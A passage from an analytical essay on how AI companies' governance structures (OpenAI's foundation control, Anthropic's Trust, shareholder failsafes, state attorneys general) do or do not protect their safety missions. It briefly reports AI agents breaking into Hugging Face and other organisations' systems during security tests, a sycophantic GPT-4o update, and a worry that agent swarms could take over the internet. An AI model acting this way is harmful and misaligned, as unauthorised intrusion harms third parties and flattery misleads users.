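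On 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Murati and Sutskever signed it, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept a seat.

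Fried and Reiter see the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman as another case of "double trouble": the directors nearly destroyed the investors' stake, yet Altman stayed and most of the people who had tried to restrain him left. Sutskever and Murati later started competing companies. Gioino adds that neither gave their company mission guardians, although both had seen the arrangement from the inside. This may suggest that they doubted it works, but founders also have an obvious reason not to appoint people who could overrule them.

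### Was safety the reason?

The directors defeated their own purpose only if they dismissed Altman to protect safety. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review found they acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but his conduct had not required it.

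The review is limited evidence because the dismissed directors' successors commissioned it and the public saw only the summary. But sworn testimony is consistent with its findings. Gioino reports that at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. The jury found against Musk, but it was not deciding whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

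Directors who don't write code or run tests depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is building. If they can't trust what they hear, they can't oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them. So OpenAI's directors may have been protecting the mission even if they didn't think any of its models was dangerous. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors' motives are uncertain, but say that the harm followed regardless.

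### Was the power at fault, or how the board used it?

In its summary, WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning important partners, carrying out a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company, but within three days their first interim chief executive and one of the directors had sided with Altman.

A better-prepared board might have hired outside investigators, written down specific examples, found a successor who would stay, and asked Microsoft whether it would keep supplying computing power before dismissing the chief executive. It could then have given employees a proper explanation on the first day. On this view, guardians can keep the power to dismiss a chief executive, but the events of 2023 show that they need staff, advice and allies before they use it.

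Better preparation would probably have improved the board's chances, but nobody knows by how much. Toner has said that the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them, so if they had moved more slowly, they might have lost their seats before they could act. And even if the board had explained its decision perfectly, employees would still have had valuable shares and an offer of work at Microsoft.

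Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if investors had appointed the directors. That is plausible for Ben & Jerry's, since few investors would have wanted a public fight over Israel. It is less clear for OpenAI, because ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives who they think have misled them, and they sometimes handle it badly. But ordinary boards are more likely to ask the main investors first, which can prevent a disaster or block a justified dismissal.

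### Companies that foundations control

Charities or foundations control many successful companies, and have controlled some of them for decades. Fried and Reiter argue that these companies' record should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because the companies either have no outside investors or have a controlling charity or foundation that needs them to make money.

| Company | Who controls it | What the controlling body wants | Outside investors? |
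|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | A trust with about 80 per cent of the votes | Income for a school | Yes |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most of the directors | A stable company, and money for research and good causes | Yes |
| Bosch | A trust with 93 per cent of the votes | To run the company, while a separate charity owns about 94 per cent of the shares | No |
| OpenAI | A foundation that appoints every director | AI that benefits humanity | Yes |

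Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep funding the school, so they would fail its pupils if they let the chocolate company give up profit for some other cause. Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, earns the money that its foundation spends on medical research. At both companies, more profit pays for more of the good work. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, may have to stop a profitable product because the product itself is dangerous.

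Even so, these arrangements can cost investors money. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff studied an attempt to sell Hershey in 2002. When the trustees announced that they would sell their controlling stake, the shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed the sale to protect the local community, the trustees gave up, and the shares fell to $65. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, Klick and Sitkoff found that the shares gained over 25 per cent when the trustees announced the sale and lost nearly 12 per cent when they cancelled it. They estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth.

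Part of that large gain would have appeared under ordinary ownership too, because buyers usually offer a premium for any company. The gain therefore doesn't show that the trustees had been running Hershey badly. The study also leaves out what the town would have lost if a buyer had closed factories there.

Denmark has many more foundation-owned companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, which makes broader comparisons possible. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen examined a sample of them over several years. They measured "managerial distance", or how separate a foundation's leaders are from its company's managers, and found that companies with more distance tended to perform better financially. Better-performing companies might have chosen to keep more distance, so the link may not be causal. The finding is still a reason to doubt OpenAI's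 decision to put most of the Foundation's directors on the company's board.

This research shows that a company can do well without investors in control, which answers the complaint that such companies must be badly run. None of it measures whether a foundation protected its mission when that mission conflicted with profit. It also doesn't address the worry that the people responsible for protecting the mission will act recklessly or fail to act.

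Foundation control doesn't prevent conflict either. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced they would leave after failing to agree with the foundation about who should sit on the board. The foundation thought the company had responded too slowly to competition in the American weight-loss drug market. Investors and the foundation could disagree about how to fix this, but both wanted the company to sell more medicine.

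### What three cases can show

Two of the three companies in Fried and Reiter's group had a public breakdown. If the three were a random sample and we had no prior opinion about the failure rate, a standard calculation would put the true rate anywhere between about 19 and 93 per cent, so the count is almost no help in predicting how a fourth company would do.

Counting companies also leaves out how long each arrangement lasted. Ben & Jerry's had its guardians for about 21 years before open conflict began, and OpenAI had combined a controlling charity with investors for more than four years before its own. Anthropic's Trust chose its first director only in 2024. If its guardians have caused no crisis, that may be because they have had little time to use their power.

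Which companies belong in the group depends on a judgement about which missions conflict sharply with profit. The news agency Reuters could be one of them. Since Reuters went public in 1984, a separate company run by trustees has held a special share that can outvote other shareholders to protect the agency's independence. The trustees have not caused anything like the trouble at Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter could reply that impartial news is what Reuters sells, so its mission and its profits rarely conflict. That is probably true, but it means the danger depends heavily on the mission and on how often guardians may intervene.

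Nobody knows what would have happened without the guardians, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. Unilever might have closed the Waterbury factory in 2008 and dropped the campaigns years earlier than it did. At OpenAI, safety-minded staff had been leaving well before the dismissal, including the people who founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of those who left after 2023 might have gone anyway, so the guardians may not be to blame for their departures.

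Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always do harm. They think another crisis at OpenAI is unlikely soon, because the new directors know what happened to the old ones, strong competitors make it less useful to hold OpenAI back, and engineers can take an abandoned project elsewhere. But they expect the risk to grow as the people and circumstances change. In 2000, nobody foresaw that the directors of Ben & Jerry's would fight its owner, Unilever, over sales in the West Bank.

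Their case shows that guardians can backfire and that founders should plan for it. But successful interventions tend to stay private, so the case does not show that guardians backfire more often than they help. The public would probably never have heard of the Waterbury dispute if the directors had not described it in a later lawsuit.

### A way to remove the guardians

Fried and Reiter's preferred remedy is a shareholder failsafe like Anthropic's, which they say makes a crisis there much less likely. Fried told Gioino that guardians who know investors can throw them out "can't go too far". The failsafe may work even if investors never use it, because guardians would hesitate to start a fight they could lose.

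A failsafe would also make sound guardians hesitate. Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave guardians alone when humanity really is in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. So a failsafe is useful only if investors can tell a wise but expensive decision from a foolish one.

Suppose Larkfield's guardians overrule its investors twelve times in twenty years. Eight of these decisions are sound, and each prevents $500 million more harm than it costs. The other four are reckless, and each wastes $500 million.

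| | Sound decisions that stand | Reckless decisions that stand | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failsafe | 8 | 4 | $2 billion |
| Failsafe, and investors judge well | 7 | 1 | $3 billion |
| Failsafe, and investors look only at the cost to themselves | 4 | 2 | $1 billion |

The failsafe raises the benefit by half when investors are discerning and cuts it by half when they are selfish. Investors have reason to judge badly, because they bear the cost of a delay while other people get most of the protection. They may also know less than the guardians about a dangerous model. If a delay prevents an attack on a hospital, there will be no evidence that it was worthwhile.

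A failsafe would not have helped much in either crisis. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's shares, so it alone would have decided any shareholder vote, and the guardians would have had no independence. At OpenAI, investors with a failsafe would probably have removed the directors that weekend. Employees and Microsoft produced almost the same result without one. In a company that depends on a few hundred engineers, the staff can act as an informal failsafe even if the governing documents give them no such power.

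Anthropic's version has also changed since Fried and Reiter wrote about it. Outside investors can no longer end the Trust without the founders' support. The founders would have to judge whether the trustees are being reckless or just inconvenient.

A company can restrain guardians without letting investors judge them. It could require guardians to give written reasons, take outside advice, or wait two weeks before dismissing a chief executive unless there is an emergency. It could also send disputes to a neutral arbitrator. Ben & Jerry's and Unilever did this when they disagreed over donations to two campaigning groups, and in March 2024 the arbitrator ruled that Unilever had acted reasonably. The ruling settled that dispute without removing anyone, though the wider conflict continued. An arbitrator would need technical help to judge an AI model, and could take too long if the launch was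 only a week away.

### What would settle the question

Fried told Gioino that if Anthropic's arrangement works for ten or fifteen years, someone might copy it. But time alone won't show whether it works, because a quiet decade could mean that the guardians solved problems early or that they never opposed anyone. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how often guardians asked for a change, what it cost, whether managers complied and what happened afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish this record after a delay long enough to protect trade secrets.

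Researchers would also need to compare companies that have guardians with rivals that have similar technology and finances. If guardians protect the mission, their companies should more often delay a risky model or refuse a harmful contract, especially when investors object, because a cautious decision that everyone supports doesn't require a guardian. If Fried and Reiter are right about the danger, companies with guardians should also have more public crises that leave the mission worse off. With so few companies to compare, a careful history of each dispute, including the ones that guardians won quietly, would be more useful than another count of failures.

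## Have mission-driven AI companies given up profit for their mission?

The people who guard a company's mission mostly work in private, but outsiders can sometimes see the company turn down money. Such a decision is good evidence that the company puts its mission ahead of profit if it was expensive, if the people in charge made it for the sake of the mission, and if neither reputation nor long-run profit explains it equally well. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that the real test for Anthropic will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

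Whether a company sacrificed profit depends on the cost it could expect when it made the decision. Larkfield made a sacrifice if it expected to lose $90 million by turning down the ministry's surveillance contract, even if customers who admired the decision later made up the loss.

Many decisions that look principled fail this test. Anthropic, for example, refuses to carry advertising and mocked OpenAI's plans for ads in an expensive Super Bowl commercial. But refusing ads costs Anthropic little, because business contracts bring in about 80 per cent of its revenue, according to Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026). The same refusal would cost OpenAI much more because it has far more users who pay nothing. Anthropic may sincerely dislike advertising, but its commercial interests explain the decision just as well.

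### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic risked losing a $200 million Pentagon contract over two limits on the use of its Claude models. According to the newsletter Nonzero, the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted explicit guarantees that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision.

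The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company still refused. In late February the Pentagon applied the label, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint that the company was trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the United States.

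The contract itself was worth only about 2 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The label could cost much more. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. The total loss is hard to estimate, partly because Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from $9 billion to more than $60 billion by September.

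That growth suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that refusing the Pentagon was good for business. Months before the dispute, Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reported that the company's concern for safety was helping it win large corporate customers. The refusal may also have helped with recruitment. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Huxiu counts 44 people who have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and nine who have gone the other way.

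But Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused, and some of its investors thought it was making a mistake. ifeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of an article in The Information, reports their complaint that Amodei wouldn't listen even to experienced technology leaders about the conflict. People with a lot of money in the company evidently did not see the refusal as a way to make more. This makes the refusal the best example so far of an AI company risking substantial profit for its mission. It also counts against Lévesque's claim that these companies settle any conflict in favour of financial interest.

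Anthropic made this sacrifice for a fairly narrow principle. It was willing to sell to the military for other purposes, and Nonzero warns readers not to treat Amodei as a "paragon of virtue" or to expect the company's policy to prevent the horrors of military AI. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's limits, but the company did accept a loss to keep them.

Anthropic's legal structure seems to have played only a small part in the refusal. Amodei led it, and the Trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board. Public benefit status gave the directors more freedom to refuse, but an ordinary board could probably have made the same decision.

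Google, an ordinary company, did something similar. In 2018 it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested. It later withdrew from bidding for a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. Google later dropped its ban on weapons work, so Anthropic's structure may matter more for how long its limits last than for whether it could set them.

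How much Anthropic will lose by refusing the Pentagon's demands depends partly on a court case that is still undecided. In August a district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain, by a 2–1 vote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. If the exclusion stands,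 other companies will know that they could be excluded for a similar refusal.

Hegseth's objection resembles Friedman's, since nobody elected Amodei to decide how the United States defends itself. But when a supplier turns down a contract, the government can still buy from someone else, and OpenAI quickly signed a contract of its own.

### The promise to stop

In the same month as the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic weakened its safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had tied the training and release of more capable models to better safeguards. *Longitudinal review*, an anonymous site critical of the company, quotes an earlier promise that if a model's abilities crossed certain thresholds, Anthropic "will pause training until" safeguards were in place. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to slow down or stop even if rivals did not.

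Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed this change among nine criticisms of Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents the list alongside Amodei's reply. Calvin also objected to a second, weaker set of rules that places no binding limits on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei conceded that the company had made some mistakes but defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

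*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that the binding commitment was in place when Anthropic was worth $4 billion and still in place at $183 billion, but was gone at $380 billion. The post doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change. Almost everything at Anthropic happened while its value was rising, so the dates are weak evidence of motive, though they do show that the promise became more expensive to keep as the company grew.

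As far as the public knows, Anthropic never had to halt training under the old rule, so its promise to pause had cost it nothing. Dropping the rule was therefore not the same as taking money to do harm. But Anthropic gave up a commitment that could have been extremely expensive, and did so before anyone could see whether it would honor it. Its structure didn't prevent this, because under the earlier policy the board could approve changes without the Trust's consent, as long as it consulted the Trust first.

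### The delay of November 2026

Nine months later Anthropic did slow down, though no rule required it to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

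Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports two other limits. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, and the pause should last until the company has better filters against misuse. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

Anthropic has not said what the delay will cost, but its sales allow a rough estimate. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10 per cent, releasing it six weeks late would cost nearly $800 million in sales, about four times the value of the Pentagon contract. This estimate excludes later sales lost from customers who switch to a rival during the delay and stay there.

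Self-interest could explain part of the decision. A thief who copied the weights would have Anthropic's most valuable property, so better security protects shareholders too. The company admitted in its prospectus that it had once underestimated how much computing power it would need. If chips are still scarce, it can serve paying customers with some of the chips it had set aside for pretraining, which would reduce the cost of waiting.

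Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. That makes it more impressive than a pause after an accident, although Anthropic had already had some warnings. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

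The delay also went further than investors might have expected. When Mowshowitz read the prospectus in October, he concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. He thought the company was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. About a month later, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was unilaterally delaying a model.

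It is unclear whether the trustees had any part in this decision. The founders' majority of the general vote probably made it easier, because shareholders who disliked it could do little except sell. That majority would also protect the founders if they ended the delay early.

Anthropic's suspension of its two most powerful models does not count as a sacrifice, because the federal government ordered it on 12 June 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that outsiders could hardly distinguish this from a voluntary pause, since the models were unavailable either way. Amodei's list of costly decisions includes an earlier delay in releasing the Mythos model, strict filters against biological weapons, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for state safety laws. Mowshowitz accepts that such decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make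 several of them.

### Giving money away

Anthropic has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have committed to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At November's offer price, the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion and the founders' pledge about $110 billion. Both figures are far larger than any plausible estimate of what the Pentagon dispute or the training delay has cost so far.

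These gifts could do enormous good, but they don't change what Anthropic builds. Larkfield could give half its profits to hospitals and still sell the model that helps people attack hospitals. The gifts are in shares, so they are also worth more when the company earns more. The founders' pledge is a personal sacrifice of the kind Friedman allowed, because the founders are giving away their own property. Other shareholders bear most of the cost of the company's fund, because its shares entitle it to profits that would otherwise go to them.

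The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment might pay for research that makes everyone's models safer, including OpenAI's. But like other donations, it is poor evidence of how a company treats the people its products may harm, because a company can donate generously from its profits without ever passing up a chance to make them.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

OpenAI made its most measurable promise in July 2023. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to this effort.

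The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered 20 per cent of only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 by 2027, the promise would have covered 20 units, spread over four years, or 2 per cent of the 2027 total. Even so, 20 units would have been a lot for a safety team in 2023, when OpenAI also needed chips to run ChatGPT.

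The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that his group was sometimes "struggling for compute". The same month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to a fifth and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

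OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how much computing power the team received. It could fairly say that other groups also did safety research, and that the team might have asked for more chips than it could use well. But the company chose the number itself and knew chips were scarce when it made the promise. If the reports are right, OpenAI backed out when the promise started to interfere with other work.

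The legal structure did nothing visible to prevent this. The charity fully controlled the company during those ten months, and the profit caps were still in place. Managers decided who received chips, and no public record shows that either the old board or its replacement insisted on the 20 per cent. Control over who runs a company does little to enforce such a promise unless someone also checks how the company uses its resources.

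### OpenAI's restraint since then

OpenAI has also made its safety rules depend more on what its rivals do. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for dangerous models, to say that it might relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and still keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Ten months later, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to hold back regardless of what its rivals did.

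In the same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because users in trials liked it, even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The update turned out to flatter people and agree with almost anything they said, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained the mistake openly, but it sacrificed little by fixing a product that people were making fun of.

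OpenAI has sometimes held back models before they caused any harm. In 2019 it released its GPT-2 language model in stages because it feared misuse. In the summer of 2025 it postponed the release of a model with freely downloadable weights so that it could run more safety tests. But these delays cost OpenAI little revenue, because it had no commercial products in 2019 and planned to give the 2025 model away.

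The most expensive example is probably OpenAI's pause in training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI then paused training for two weeks and added security controls. That is a long pause for a company in such a competitive industry, though OpenAI has not said what it cost. But before resuming training, any sensible board would have wanted to know why its company's software had attacked another firm. The risk of lawsuits and new laws explains the pause about as well as the mission does.

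Altman also cited safety when he ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. According to Huxiu, he called it unwise while work on safety and alignment remained unfinished. Staying private may spare the company some pressure from investors. But postponing a listing doesn't slow the development of any model, and OpenAI has since struggled to raise money at the price it wanted, which would be reason enough to wait even without safety concerns.

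OpenAI's public record shows real caution, but no sacrifice of profit as convincing as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon. This may partly reflect what each company chooses to publicise, since a team at OpenAI might have abandoned a profitable product without anyone outside hearing of it. Still, OpenAI is older and, until 2025, had stronger formal limits on profit, so its structure does not seem to have produced more sacrifice.

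### Does restraint help if rivals carry on?

A company can give up profit without doing much good. Suppose Larkfield loses four months of sales while it repairs the model that helps people attack hospitals, but a rival releases an equally dangerous one after a month. Larkfield's sacrifice would then protect hospitals for only that first month.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argues for slowing down. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out attacks, so researchers have something useful to study. Meanwhile, AI has begun to speed up its own development. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the internet.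 He argues that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, and he committed Anthropic to taking only the first on its own, which is to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which may need government help to be legal. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's. Within hours of publication, Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. They gave up nothing by agreeing, and their support will mean more if one of them also delays a model.

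Anthropic's own delay looks very small by this standard. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use whatever its researchers have learned since November.

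The waiting period would do more, because it would keep each new model out of the work of building the next one for a while. The group's median estimates assume that developers apply it throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
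| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they depend on a model of a process that nobody has seen before. Lifland would still prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and the world would lose its benefits.

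Anthropic's main stated aims for the delay were to keep thieves from taking its next model and to make that model behave better. If it achieves either, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive elsewhere on almost the same date. The estimate of two to three days is a much better objection to the claim that a six-week delay by one company will give governments time to prepare.

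One company's restraint helps most when the harm comes from its own conduct. If Anthropic refuses to help with mass surveillance, its staff and models take no part in it, regardless of what OpenAI sells. Whether that refusal reduces the number of people under surveillance depends on how good the substitutes are and what conditions the other suppliers set.

### Must a careful developer stay in front?

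Anthropic has long tried to deal with the problem of rivals by leading them, a strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". A company that succeeds while being careful shows others that they can too, and competition for staff and customers makes them copy it. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

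This plausibly explains how good behaviour spreads, at least when it requires little sacrifice. A rival may publish its own safety report to win over an engineer, but it has less reason to match a competitor's six-week delay when it could use that time to catch up.

Amodei acknowledges that the race-to-the-top strategy works best for a company at the front, but that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. That would be a bad outcome if, as he believes, even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes works to some extent, though less powerfully.

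The argument for staying in front also makes it harder to tell profit from mission. If safety requires Anthropic to lead, then almost anything that helps it win customers also serves humanity, including its computing contracts and the use of Claude to speed up AI research. The distinction is harder still because, in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan depends on using its models to build better ones, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. A mandatory waiting period would slow that work.

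Anthropic's leaders may well be right that the world is safer with them at the frontier, but outsiders need to know what would persuade them to give up the lead. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is very demanding, and it gives little indication of what Anthropic would do with a model that is probably safe but would be safer with another three months' work. According to The State of AI, an employee who left Anthropic made the more modest criticism that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are advancing.

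### What would settle the question

The next good test could come within weeks. Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January, and Amodei has said it will wait longer if necessary. If a rival releases a better model over the holidays and Anthropic keeps waiting because its security is still below the standard it set for itself, that will be strong evidence that it will give up profit for safety. If Anthropic meets the standard and starts on time, outsiders will learn less, because the company will not have had to choose between profit and safety.

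They will also need some way to check. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could report what standard the company set, when it met that standard, and who argued for starting sooner. OpenAI could let outsiders do the same for its safety policy, and publish each year what share of its computing power goes to safety research, using a definition fixed in advance. If a company recorded the expected cost of each cautious decision beforehand, it could later show that it hadn't simply been lucky with the publicity.

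Anthropic's decisions in a bad quarter would be even more revealing. Sharma (2026) suggests in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and delayed its next model in a year when its revenue grew more than sixfold. If it makes similar decisions while sales are falling and rivals are ahead, growth will not explain how it could afford them.

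## Who can enforce the mission?

If Anthropic or OpenAI began putting profit ahead of its mission, anyone who sued to stop it would need standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Few people have standing, and most of those who do would gain financially from the change.

### Shareholders with enough shares

Delaware law lets shareholders of a PBC sue directors who neglect the balancing duty, but only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, they need only own 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

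Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 for the November offering. At that price, 2 per cent of its roughly 17 billion shares would be worth about $28 billion, but about 24,100 shares are now enough to reach the threshold. A thousand people who own 25 shares each could therefore qualify together, and many employees probably own enough to qualify alone.

OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders must own the full 2 per cent to sue, a stake worth about $17 billion at the company's March valuation. The Foundation and Microsoft own that much, and few others do. The Foundation can dismiss the directors, so it has little need to sue. A stock market listing would let far more shareholders defend the mission in court, though critics worry that it would also weaken the mission.

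Standing allows a shareholder to sue but does not guarantee that the suit will succeed. Suppose Larkfield is a listed PBC, its directors accept the ministry's $90 million surveillance contract, and a shareholder with $2 million of stock sues.

1. She will probably have to sue on the company's behalf. She must then have owned shares when the directors took the decision, and must either ask them to bring the case themselves or show that they couldn't consider the request fairly. The directors' own shares are not enough to prove this.
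2. She must show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict, or decided as no sensible person would. But the minutes record that they read the safety staff's report, discussed the protesters for an hour and decided that the revenue mattered more.
3. Even if she wins, damages normally go to Larkfield, which made money from the contract and has no obvious loss to recover. She can ask the court to stop the contract, but lawyers who work for a share of the damages have little reason to take her case.

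A shareholder who sued because Larkfield had *refused* the contract would find the last step easier, since the refusal cost $90 million, but the directors would be just as hard to beat on the second step. Formally, the law treats neglect of the public and neglect of profit alike, but usually only neglect of profit causes a financial loss that can be claimed.

Latsonas points out that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires. Latsonas expects this uncertainty to let companies enjoy the reputation of the PBC form while they go on putting shareholders first, though it might instead make a nervous board more careful.

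### Why the public cannot sue

The people a public benefit corporation (PBC) promises to help cannot sue over how its directors balance its mission against other interests. Legislators withheld this right because it would be impractical. A mission to benefit humanity has about eight billion beneficiaries, and some will object to any decision the company makes. If all of them could sue, directors would spend much of their time in court, and judges would end up making many of the company's decisions.

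Latsonas explains the difficulty through *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case about two partners who had leased a property. As the lease was ending, Salmon accepted a more valuable deal from the landlord without telling Meinhard, and the court ordered him to share it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a fiduciary owes "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". The court could enforce that strict duty because it knew who had lost out and what Salmon had taken. OpenAI's Charter describes a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, and Latsonas doubts that a duty this broad can bind anyone.

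People whom a company injures can still sue under ordinary law. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that OpenAI faces several wrongful death suits that blame ChatGPT for contributing to self-harm and violence. If criminals used Larkfield's model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could try to prove negligence. But it could sue only after it was harmed, and it could bring the same claim against a company with no mission.

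### What OpenAI promised two states

Charities have the same problem. Donors and beneficiaries generally can't sue over how a charity uses its money, so centuries ago English law gave the Crown the job of enforcement, and American states give it to their attorneys general. Voters elect the attorneys general of both California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. This partly answers Friedman's complaint that nobody chose the people who decide what the public interest requires.

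The two attorneys general have had more visible success than anyone else in holding an AI company to its mission. According to Latsonas, they raised the possibility of blocking OpenAI's restructuring, and long negotiations followed. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control, and in October 2025 both states allowed a revised restructuring to go ahead.

California put its terms into a memorandum of understanding, which sets out the conditions on which the state would not object. Delaware published similar conditions. Between them, the two documents require the following:

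- The Foundation keeps control of the company, including the power to appoint and remove its directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission.
- The Foundation keeps its safety committee and gives it proper staff and resources.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, do not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI gives Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

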